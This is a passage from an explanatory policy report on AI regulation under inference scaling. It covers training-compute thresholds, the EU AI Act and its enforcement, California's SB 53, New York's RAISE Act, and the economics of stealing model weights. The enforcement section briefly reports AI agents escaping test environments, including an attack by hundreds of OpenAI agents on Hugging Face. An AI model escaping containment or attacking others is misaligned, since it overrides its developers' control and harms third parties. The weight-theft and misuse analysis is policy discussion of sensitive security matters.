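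Developers can also exploit exemptions for safety work by describing ordinary improvements as risk reduction. Casper and colleagues would require an itemised report that justifies every estimate and exemption, so that auditors can check it. They would also set separate thresholds for compute and for cost. With only one threshold, a developer could stay under it by choosing between human-written data, which is expensive but uses no compute, and machine-written data, which is cheap but takes many FLOP.

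These principles deal well with inference during training, because generating data is part of development, but they leave out the inference that customers pay for. A stricter accounting standard might cover the small firm because of its experiments, but how long its customers ran the model would make no difference.

### Testing at a stated inference budget

Capability triggers are more directly tied to danger. Ord suggested that regulators could rely more on evaluations of what a model can do with a large inference budget. He noted that the EU could do this because the AI Act lets its AI Office designate models by their capabilities, but that California's SB 53 would not allow it. He added that the EU's Code of Practice, which spells out duties for the most advanced models, already requires developers to account for inference compute.

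Test results depend on the size of the budget, as AISI's hacking tests showed, and even modest differences can change how models rank. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, think the limit of a model's capabilities is becoming too hard to find. They favour estimating what an actor with given resources could get the model to do in a given time. A test might allow $10,000 and a month to represent a criminal group, and far more to represent an intelligence service.

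Such tests can be affordable. At $2 per million tokens, a 50-million-token attempt costs $100, so the small firm could run a thousand attempts for $100,000. At forty times that price, they would cost $4 million.

A harder problem is that other people will use the model in ways its developer never tried. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex hacking system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Governments can also combine a model with data that no developer holds, such as details of undisclosed software flaws. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance by the same amount as a 1,000-fold increase in pre-training compute would have.

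Ball and Ramakrishnan have other objections to capability triggers. Researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. Some of those properties may emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. And if a developer takes on duties only when it finds a dangerous ability, it has a reason not to look for one.

A compute filter removes much of that last incentive, because a developer above the threshold has to run the tests whatever it expects to find. *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) recommended this pairing to a working group advising California's governor. LawAI is the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation. The pairing does not address the small firm, however, unless the filter is below 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

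Some critics doubt that extra inference and tools change the risk much, because the underlying model still limits what they can achieve. Many of the best-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues reply that as widely available models improve, more people can do dangerous things with them, even if the best results still require a frontier model.

### Declaring the maximum budget

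Caparelli Piochi proposes that a developer make an "inference budget declaration" stating the most reasoning a customer can request in a single call to the model, and run its dangerous-capability tests at that maximum. Regulators would check the declaration against logs and signed API specifications. For high-risk applications, the developer would also store the model's full reasoning and let auditors read it on request.

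This would stop a developer from testing a model with short answers and then selling it with long ones. Caparelli Piochi thinks regulators could add the requirements to the EU's Code of Practice as technical annexes without a research breakthrough. *The Inference Gap* makes the same criticism of developers' own responsible scaling policies, which also assume that training largely fixes what a model can do.

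A limit on each call only weakly limits a whole task, though. Caparelli Piochi acknowledges that an AI agent can call a model hundreds of times while working through a task. If the small firm declares a maximum of 100,000 tokens per call and a customer's agent makes 500 calls, the task takes 50 million tokens. The best models AISI tested completed 14-hour hacking tasks at that budget, so tests of single calls at 100,000 tokens would probably miss the ability. A declared limit per customer would be more informative, but customers could open several accounts.

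The declaration also needs a separate rule for who must make it. If it were an annex to the duties for the most advanced models, it would not bind a firm whose model falls below the threshold. For open-weight models, Caparelli Piochi proposes disclosure in the documentation instead, since the developer does not control how other people run them. A small model distilled from a stronger one may not need long inference, so its developer would have to disclose where the training data came from.

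### Monitoring inference compute, data and algorithms

Caputo wanted regulators to look for new bottlenecks in case pre-training stopped being one. They could require companies that train on more than a set amount of data, or on sensitive kinds of data, to report it and submit their models for evaluation. Models specialised for biology might face stricter requirements. Caputo doubted that data would be a complete answer, because developers can now generate their own. He also suggested tracking promising research methods across the industry, since there are likely to be fewer methods than companies using them.

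*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* similarly calls it prudent to include inference in any measure used to quantify performance. Under Caputo's version, the cloud company would report when a model's inference compute had passed some level above its training compute. Suppose each long answer from the small firm's model takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP, a hundred times Ord's rough figure for an ordinary answer. The model's inference compute would pass its training compute after 35 million answers, whether or not anyone was misusing it.

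The large firm owns its data centres, so no cloud company would report it. If the firm rented them, it might qualify for Caputo's exemption for trusted users.

Goemans and colleagues would look for unusual patterns of inference rather than total use. A sudden jump in a customer's inference, together with an automated warning about dangerous content, could justify reading selected logs. They are unsure whether misuse takes enough compute to stand out, and whether such monitoring would be legal or commercially practical. Caputo was also worried about rights, warning that a government able to monitor AI use in detail could abuse that power.

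### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in July 2025, proposed a trigger based on a company's spending. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration, and they say a legislature could count spending on compute alone. The trigger would cover the large firm even if it never released a model, but not the small firm, which spends less than a twelfth of the threshold.

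The proposal was a change of emphasis for Ball, who in 2024 had preferred rules on what people do with AI. He and Ramakrishnan now argued that such rules can be more burdensome than rules on developers. They wrote that a bill Texas considered in 2025 might have required a small business to write an impact assessment if it advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm would have chosen who saw the ad.

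They compare AI developers with banks. Much financial regulation applies to the institution because a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe financial product risky. Similarly, widely used AI systems constantly face new attacks, and their safety depends on how well the company monitors and repairs them. Medicines, by contrast, rarely become more dangerous after they ship, so US law regulates drugs largely one product at a time.

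Rules for whole companies could address dangers that do not come from any single model. For example, a developer might let a foreign government steal an important algorithm, fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, or connect a capable agent with little knowledge of biology to a weaker model that contains dangerous biological data. Company rules could also require reports on new capabilities at regular intervals, so regulators would not have to define when a modified model becomes a new one. Ord thought the secrecy of internal models strengthened the case for this approach.

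A company could try to evade the trigger by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that US law already has tests for whether companies are under common control, such as those in banking and labour law. They also expect a sham to be easy to recognise, because so few companies can claim to be at the frontier.

Ball and Ramakrishnan have more difficulty with dangerous models from smaller firms. They think the largest developers would still need their own rules if smaller firms made such models, because the largest developers' systems would pose the newest risks. A separate company-based regime might cover the smaller firms if their number were manageable. If many firms made such models, they say they have no very good answer. Strict controls on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international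 cooperation.

Goemans and colleagues see company rules as a foundation for other measures. They warn that licensing can protect established companies from competition and that internal risk procedures can turn into paperwork. Weil and colleagues prefer compute thresholds, combined with other criteria, to thresholds based on the developer, arguing that the distinctive problems of advanced models come from the models themselves.

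As chips get cheaper, more developers cross a fixed FLOP threshold, including ones that pose little danger. A fixed dollar threshold has the opposite problem, because a developer that spends $900 million a year can train a stronger model each year and remain exempt.

### Keeping the numbers current

Weil and colleagues called updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy". They expected any fixed threshold to become outdated by default, so that it would cover harmless models, miss dangerous ones, or both. The final draft of California's SB 1047 adjusted its definition of a covered model for inflation but included no other way to update it.

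They thought legislators had understandable reasons for leaving such provisions out. Companies want to know which rules will apply to them, and legislators worry that an agency will extend its powers or lack the expertise to use them well. They proposed naming a competent agency, scheduling its reviews and writing limits into the statute. A purpose clause could restrict changes to the most advanced models and to models that substantially increase a named risk. The agency would also need the power to act between reviews when the technology changes suddenly. Casper and colleagues suggested revisiting thresholds and accounting standards every three or six months.

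Ball and Ramakrishnan say another advantage of the company trigger is that the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models. They also doubt that regular updates can keep a FLOP threshold useful if the link between training compute and capability keeps weakening.

An agency could lower the threshold enough to cover the small firm. However, Weil and colleagues also list small businesses and start-ups among the groups a legislature might exempt, which would exclude the firm again. They suggest lighter tiers as an alternative, under which a small developer might report on its model without carrying out the full set of evaluations.

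### The two developers compared

| Rule | Does it cover the small firm? | Does it cover the large firm? |
|---|---|---|
| EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, as Ord reads the Act | No, unless the Commission designates its model | Not until the model goes on the EU market |
| Ord's 10²⁶ and 10²⁴ thresholds | Yes | Yes, if duties apply before release |
| 10²⁵ threshold with the accounting rules of Casper and colleagues | Depends on its experiments and on any free model it used | Yes, if duties apply before release |
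| Capability tests at a stated inference budget | Only if the rule requires small developers to test | Yes, if the rule requires tests of internal models |
| Caparelli Piochi's budget declaration | Only if the duty extends below 10²⁵ FLOP | No, unless use by staff counts as deployment |
| Caputo's cloud reports on inference compute | Yes, once it has enough customers | No, because it owns its data centres |
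| Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion trigger | No | Yes |
| Threshold with regular updates, as Weil and colleagues advise | Only if the agency lowers it and does not exempt small firms | Yes, if duties apply before release |

Ord's pair of thresholds is the only proposal that could cover both developers without a further decision about who must test or report. It still needs a provision on internal use, and it would also cover many firms that sell nothing dangerous. The company trigger covers internal use without an extra provision, but it works only if no small firm builds a model that warrants regulation.

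A legislature could combine these triggers, covering a company if it spends more than $1 billion or if its model both exceeds a lower FLOP threshold and fails a capability test. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider either-or triggers and a hybrid in which training a single 10²⁶ FLOP model brings all of a company's activities under regulation. The hybrid would cover the company even if it kept the model in-house. Requiring a company to meet both a size and a compute threshold narrows coverage to large companies with large models, whereas an either-or rule widens it. California's SB 53 uses both a compute and a revenue threshold.

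An either-or rule would still do little about a stranger who runs a published copy of the small firm's model for a very long time. The firm could test the model before publishing it, but could not limit its use afterwards. For risks of this kind, Ball and Ramakrishnan, like Goemans and colleagues, turn to protecting the likely targets. Goemans and colleagues cite the example of the US government's AI Action Plan, which requires federally funded researchers to order synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers with robust screening. That safeguard works the same way regardless of how much compute went into the model that designed the sequence.

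## What lawmakers and regulators did with training-compute thresholds

Lawmakers took up few of these proposals. In December 2026 the EU's AI Act and California's main AI safety law still began with a count of training FLOP, and neither counted the compute customers use after a model's release. Most changes after o1 concerned narrower questions, such as which parts of training count and whether a developer must also have a large revenue.

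### Article 51 of the EU's AI Act

As of 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law still had two routes to the "systemic risk" label. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP were presumed to qualify, and the Commission could also designate models. The threshold had no revenue condition, so it applied equally to a start-up and to Google.

Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in July 2026, when the EU amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not markedly change Article 51.

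The Act defines "high-impact" capabilities relative to the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise as those models improve. A small model that uses heavy inference to match last year's best models may therefore fall outside the definition.

### Which compute the Commission counts

In July 2025 the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explained how developers should count training compute. As a general rule, developers must include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities before deployment. This covers pre-training, fine-tuning and also reinforcement learning, since it updates the weights. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

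Inference during training also counts, with one large exception. If a developer trains on synthetic data that it keeps private, it must count the compute used to generate that data, including any data it discarded. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. A developer that uses 10²⁵ FLOP to generate a million very long answers as training data must therefore count all of that compute.

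The Commission makes an exception for synthetic data that anyone can access, because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. Read literally, this exception would let the same developer remove the 10²⁵ FLOP from its count by publishing its million answers. The rule that Casper and colleagues proposed for recent free releases would close this gap.

Ansari's claim that the Act does not address inference therefore holds only for deployment. A user who spends 10,000 times the usual compute on a question adds nothing to the model's total.

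The Commission also excludes:

- evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses;
- research whose only benefit is what people learn from it, including failed experiments with synthetic data;
- training the parent model in a distillation;
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning.

The distillation rule matters most for small reasoning models like o1-mini. Suppose a parent model with 10¹² parameters took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and then generates 10¹² tokens of private training data for a smaller model. At two FLOP per parameter per token, generating the data takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The small model's total includes that amount but none of the 10²⁶ FLOP used to train the parent, so it can stay below the threshold while inheriting much of what the parent learned. Pistillo and Villalobos had proposed instead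 that a model should be covered if the older model it was derived from was covered.

When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, which Epoch AI wrote with Google DeepMind's policy writers. The paper lists distillation, synthetic data, reward models and reasoning training among the methods that have since made pre-training compute a weaker measure of capability. The Commission includes only some of these methods when it counts training compute.

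### Later modifications

When a developer keeps training its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to the old. This also applies after release, so a model launched at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could cross the threshold a year later through further reinforcement learning.

The rules are looser for a company that modifies someone else's model, which takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose a firm downloads a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and uses another 2 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning to make it a reasoning model. The combined total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, over the threshold, but the firm has added only 22%, so it takes on none of these duties under this test. The 15% rule that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed would have covered the firm. The Commission admitted that few modifications may meet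 its criterion today and called it "primarily forward-looking".

The one-third test also gives an odd result when the firm cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute. If that model is an ordinary general-purpose one, the limit falls to a third of the 10²³ FLOP at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose. The firm's 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP is then about 60 times the limit.

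### Measuring the total

Developers estimate training compute themselves, either from the chips they used, adjusted for how busy the chips were, or from the model's size and training data. In one of the Commission's examples, 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips at half their peak speed comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At that speed, 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over three weeks.

The estimate may be off by 30%, so a developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ could have used 1.04 × 10²⁵ and still have followed the guidance. Checking the figures is harder. The EU's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* covers how to verify both declared and undeclared training runs.

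### Before release and inside the company

The Commission expects developers to estimate a model's total training compute before a large run, and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. Notification can therefore come before the model exists. The duty to assess and reduce risks begins when the main pre-training run starts.

These duties fall on companies that put a model on the EU market. The Commission interprets this broadly to include offering a model through an app or a programming interface, and using it for internal processes that are essential to a service sold to others or that affect people's rights in the EU. A company that uses a model only to help its own researchers seems to fall outside both internal cases. Ord's worry about strong models that are kept in-house therefore still applies under the guidelines, though in a weaker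 form than he gave it.

### Exemption and designation

A developer over the threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it must supply evidence, such as benchmark results, and it keeps all its duties while the Commission decides. It cannot succeed by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk, not as proof that there is none.

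According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission can also designate models that may pose systemic risks without meeting the compute threshold. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. *Annex XIII* of the Act lists the criteria, which include benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. Inference compute is not on the list, but the Commission could still judge a model by what it does with a large token budget.

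The test is again whether a model is equivalent to the most advanced models in capabilities or impact. It works well for a cheap model that rivals the leaders or one with a very wide reach, but less well for an obscure model, even if someone could make it dangerous by running it for long enough.

No regulator appears to have designated a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP by early December 2026. DeepSeek-R1, which apparently fell below that threshold, would have been an obvious candidate.

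### The Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does mention heavy inference. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

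Signatories to its safety and security chapter agree to draw out a model's abilities during tests as fully as a realistic attacker could, by adjusting test-time compute, tools and the software around the model. They also agree to run lighter evaluations at suitable points in a model's life, and an increase in inference compute is one of those suggested. These commitments partly overlap with Caparelli Piochi's budget declaration.

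This part of the Code applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. It improves the testing of models that meet the threshold but does not cover small models that the threshold misses.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models released in the EU before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

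The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these developers, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Arab48 noted that such requests are not findings of a breach. The Commission did not name the companies, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them make only models below the threshold.

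Complaints and whistleblowers could help the AI Office find models that a FLOP count misses. When enforcement began, the office opened a channel for each, and another for firms that build products on other companies' models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

The first dispute was about models that the threshold almost certainly covered. On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped test environments, including the summer attack by more than 700 OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some from the press. She told ECO that requests for information always come first and that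 investigations could follow (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover models still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. That reading may be challenged in court. If it holds, the Act reaches an in-house model only after something has gone wrong. Lowering the compute threshold would not change this, because the Act would still apply only once a model affected the EU market.

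In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still reported the questions to the two companies as the main enforcement news. It also reported a call from civil society groups for EU leaders to back full enforcement.

### The US executive order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, set the first compute threshold that any government put into effect. Companies had to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological models, including how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second, enough to reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days at full speed.

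The order set no revenue condition and did not specify whether fine-tuning or reinforcement learning counted towards the total. In 2024 that hardly mattered, because, as Heim and Koessler noted, no publicly known model had reached 10²⁶. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, in January 2025, a month before Grok-3 was released, so the problem that Ball had described never arose under it.

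### Newsom's veto

SB 1047 would have put much heavier duties on developers in California. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have created a new covered model, while lighter modification would have produced a derivative of the original.

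Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, 17 days after OpenAI announced o1. In his veto message he wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and would have applied strict standards to even basic functions if a large model performed them.

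In his first objection he doubted, as Hooker and Ball did, that size was a good guide to danger. But he did not base this objection on inference scaling, and he did not permanently reject compute thresholds.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same figure of 10²⁶. Legislators had made three changes relevant to reasoning models.

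Under the law, a developer must count the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification it makes to an earlier model. A company that applied a great deal of reinforcement learning to someone else's model would therefore have to count both the original training and its own, without the EU's one-third allowance. The definition does not mention synthetic data, so it is less clear than the Commission's guidelines on whether to count the compute used to generate it.

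The heaviest duties apply only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. Smaller developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about a new model and reporting serious incidents. Ord describes the combined test as a way of identifying which firms must be transparent, which is close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted from a company trigger. The test still requires at least one very large model, and the duties apply mostly to models above the compute threshold. The law would not require a transparency report for a small reasoning model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, even if the company releasing it had billions in revenue.

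The third change requires large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. This covers unreleased models at large firms, which the EU's AI Act may miss. Beginning in 2027, California's technology department must also recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but the legislature would have to adopt them. State officials cannot designate a model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations as covered by the law.

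The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training compute. It also covered some models distilled from a frontier model, which benefit most from the EU's way of counting compute. Before signing the act in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed changes with legislators that brought it closer to California's law, including the $500 million revenue test. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

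| Instrument | Threshold (FLOP) | What counts | Does deployment inference count? | Other triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the 2025 guidelines | 10²⁵ | Pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and private synthetic data | No | Designation by capability or impact | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ (10²³ for biology) | Training, with no stages specified | No | Very large computing clusters | Revoked in January 2025 |
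| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ | Training; fine-tuning above 3 × 10²⁵ makes a new covered model | No | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | No | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar to SB 53 | No | Revenue above $500 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |

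### Surviving in law and catching the right models

Ball expected thresholds to fail, but he was wrong about legislation. Two of the five instruments in the table are gone, but reasoning models were not the reason for either. After o1 was released, California and New York passed laws with a threshold of 10²⁶, and the EU moved from writing its rule to enforcing it. Casper and colleagues list further proposals tied to cost or compute, including Michigan's HB 4668.

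Ball's forecast was also about whether the rules would do what their drafters wanted, and a law can stay in force while covering the wrong models. There is much less evidence on that question. The AI Office has had its powers for only four months and has announced no decision that depended on whether a model was above or below 10²⁵.

The AI Office may have designated no models below the threshold because none deserved it. It may also not have looked, or not know enough about how people run small models to make a case. Caputo had warned that, with dozens of capable developers, the AI Office would rely on the threshold because it lacked staff. In its first months, its known follow-up questions went to two of the largest developers, which fits his warning. But it could equally have started with those companies because their agents had just attacked other firms.

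There is stronger evidence that the EU's threshold will cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects that, even at the low end of its range, 103 models will exceed the threshold by the end of 2028, and most of them could not plausibly be among "the most advanced". If the Commission keeps the threshold, it will have to consider many exemption requests. If it raises the threshold to 10²⁶, about half as many models will be covered, but more of the models that can make up for modest training with heavy inference will fall below it, and the Commission will be able to reach those only by designating them.

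## Whether stolen weights became more or less valuable

These laws place duties on developers, so they cannot restrain someone who copies a finished model and runs it elsewhere. Before o1, security researchers treated a model's weights as the asset an AI company most needed to protect. Ord argued in February 2025 that inference scaling would make weights less worth stealing. Eight months later he added an exception for thieves who need only a few answers.

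### What a thief needed in 2024

The main study of weight theft, *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), came out a few months before o1. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for it, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. The study concentrated on weights because they combine everything that is hard to obtain. Training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million, and the developer had also needed data and better algorithms. A thief gets the results of all that and needs only the model's architecture and compute for inference. The architecture is the layout of the model's network, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. RAND put the cost of inference at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens.

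RAND listed 38 ways to steal the weights, including password guessing, bribery and armed break-ins. It also defined five security levels based on which attackers each should stop. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups and disgruntled employees. Level 5 should stop the top-priority operations of the states with the best hackers. RAND thought nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against those states, and that the necessary defences might take five years to build.

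At RAND's price, a thousand-token answer costs half a cent, so a thief in 2024 could almost ignore the cost of running the model. An answer of 100,000 tokens costs 50 cents, and one of 10 million costs $50.

### What a thief saves

Ord considered a case in which training compute stays at about GPT-4's level while developers use 100 times more inference. Stealing the weights would save only the cost of training a GPT-4-class model. That cost had been falling about fourfold a year as chips and algorithms improved, so after two years the theft would save a sixteenth as much. The thief would still have to pay for inference, which at the scale of a leading chatbot would cost far more than the developer had spent on training.

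The lifetime cost formula shows how much more. Leaving out post-training, a model takes ND units of compute to train and dNI to run. Theft removes the first term, so the share of the total that a thief saves is

ND ÷ (ND + dNI) = D ÷ (D + dI)

The model's size, N, cancels out, so the comparison is between the number of tokens the thief will generate (dI) and the number the developer used in pre-training (D). The table uses Ord's values for a GPT-4-class model, which took 10²⁵ FLOP to train on 10¹³ tokens.

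| What the thief wants | Answers | Tokens per answer | FLOP to run | Share saved by theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mass service with ordinary answers | 10¹⁰ | 10³ | 10²⁵ | 50% |
| A mass service with 100 times the inference | 10¹⁰ | 10⁵ | 10²⁷ | about 1% |
| A few ordinary answers | 10³ | 10³ | 10¹⁸ | almost 100% |
| A few answers with 10,000 times the inference | 10³ | 10⁷ | 10²² | 99.9% |

RAND's dollar figures give nearly the same result. Generating ten billion answers of 100,000 tokens each would cost up to $5 billion, so a thief who avoided GPT-4's $78 million training cost would save about 1.5% of the total spending on training and inference. Generating a thousand answers of 10 million tokens each would cost up to $50,000, so the thief would save more than 99.9%.

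The 1% is probably too low. It rises to about 3% if we count 6 FLOP per parameter for each training token and 2 for each generated token, as Villalobos and Atkinson did. The formula also leaves out failed experiments and research. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about ten times as much on research and development compute as on final training runs. If a thief avoided ten times the cost of the final run, theft would save about 9%. But some of that research went into models OpenAI never released, and a thief could learn some of the rest from published papers.

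Ord's conclusion depends more on his assumption that training compute stays flat. If the stolen model had taken 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train (Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4) and the mass service still took 10²⁷ to run, stealing it would save a third of the total compute. A larger model would normally use more compute per answer, which would lower that share. In October 2025 Ord raised the assumed plateau to GPT-5's level and kept the argument, but now said inference scaling would only "somewhat" reduce the value of securing weights.

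Inference used during training counts against Ord's argument, because its gains are stored in the weights and a thief gets them without paying for that inference. The argument applies only to the extra inference that users pay for.

### A thief with a few questions

Ord makes an exception for a thief who wants very good results on only a few tasks, such as obtaining a chemical or biological weapon, and can now get them from more models.

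The last row of the table fits this case. At full speed, about 53 of Nvidia's A100 chips could perform 10²² FLOP in a week, whereas training the model in that time would take about 53,000. In practice chips run below full speed, and the thief needs machines with enough memory to hold the model, but the operation is still small. Theft already saved such a thief almost the whole cost before reasoning models, which changed how much the thousand answers are worth. By Ord's old rule of thumb, 10,000 times the inference makes a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP perform like one trained with almost 10²⁸, provided the gains don't level off first.

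Share of cost is also an odd way to measure what a terrorist group gains from stolen weights, since the group was never going to train a model. Its realistic alternative is an account with the developer, who can monitor how it uses the model. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic banned and reported accounts after finding that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic could not have detected or cut off the same use of a stolen copy. Freedom from monitoring is worth the same to the group whether an answer costs a cent or $50, as long as the group can pay.

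Kidd doubted that it could. RAND's price may be too low for a large reasoning model, so a fairer test is the $80 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for o3-pro. At that price, an answer of 10 million tokens costs $800, and a thousand such answers cost $800,000. That cost would stop a lone criminal but probably not a well-funded group, and OpenAI's price presumably includes a profit that a thief would not pay.

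Ord's example is less convincing than his general point. In AISI's tests, large token budgets helped with hacking but not with medical conversations. Advice on making a pathogen is probably closer to the medical case, so a hacker with stolen weights has more to gain from inference scaling than a would-be bioterrorist.

If more models can reach the needed level, a thief no longer has to steal the best one. An older or smaller model may do, and its owner may guard it less carefully. The thief may not need to steal at all, since companies publish strong models for anyone to download. CBS News reported that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, says its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the best closed models but performs at the frontier in some categories. So Ord's exception raises the value of unpublished second-tier weights, but it gives a thief with a few tasks less reason to attack the best-guarded companies.

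RAND's study excluded models whose weights were not critical to secure, for example because their capabilities posed no risk to public safety. A company that judges a model's risk by testing its short answers could leave a dangerous model poorly guarded.

### A smaller file is easier to carry out

If developers get better performance from inference rather than more parameters, the file a thief has to copy is smaller. RAND had expected the weights of leading models, which already took up terabytes, to keep growing, and thought their size made theft easier to detect or prevent. One of its long-term recommendations was a physical limit on how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights.

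Kidd noticed that reasoning models make limits on outgoing data a weaker defence against weight theft. If a data centre lets out 10 gigabytes a day, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take 100 days to steal. A model a tenth the size would take 10 days, leaving the operator much less time to notice. The developer could set a tighter limit, but it still has to send out customers' answers, and longer answers use more of the allowance.

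It is unclear whether leading models stayed small. Few developers publish parameter counts, so outsiders can't tell whether the weight file a thief would want in late 2026 is larger or smaller than the one RAND considered.

### A state with many chips

In late 2024, Lennart Heim, by then at RAND, discussed the theft of weights with Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, in the ChinaTalk interview. Heim called it a "shortcut". Training may need tens of thousands of chips, he said, but it produces a file of a few gigabytes or terabytes, and whoever gets the file needs far fewer chips or avoids the need altogether. He thought leaks from American companies completely undermined American export controls on chips.

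In the same conversation he explained why reasoning models need more chips to serve the same number of people. The two points are compatible, because theft removes the need for chips to train a model, while inference scaling increases the need for chips to run it. Miller mostly asked questions and took no firm position on theft, but he suggested that if running models matters more than training them, export controls become more about a country's productivity and less about particular military uses.

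A state with plenty of chips mainly saves time. Take one with 100,000 A100 chips running at full speed:

- It could train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in under four days.
- It could train one with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 27 weeks.
- It would need about a year to produce the ten billion long answers in the table.

Stealing the smaller model saves the state a few days of chip time, plus whatever it would have spent on research and data. Stealing the larger one saves half a year of chip time, or a full year if the chips run at half speed, on top of the research and data. The time saved grows with the size of the training run, so if training runs are growing again, theft is becoming more useful to such a state.

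The thief's head start doesn't last, because the owner keeps improving the model and training an equivalent gets cheaper every year. Kidd argues that a country with more chips could still outcompete the thief. That seems right for an economy-wide rollout, where each additional worker or company needs more compute. Heim made a similar point about research, telling ChinaTalk that ten times the compute in effect means ten times as many AI "employees".

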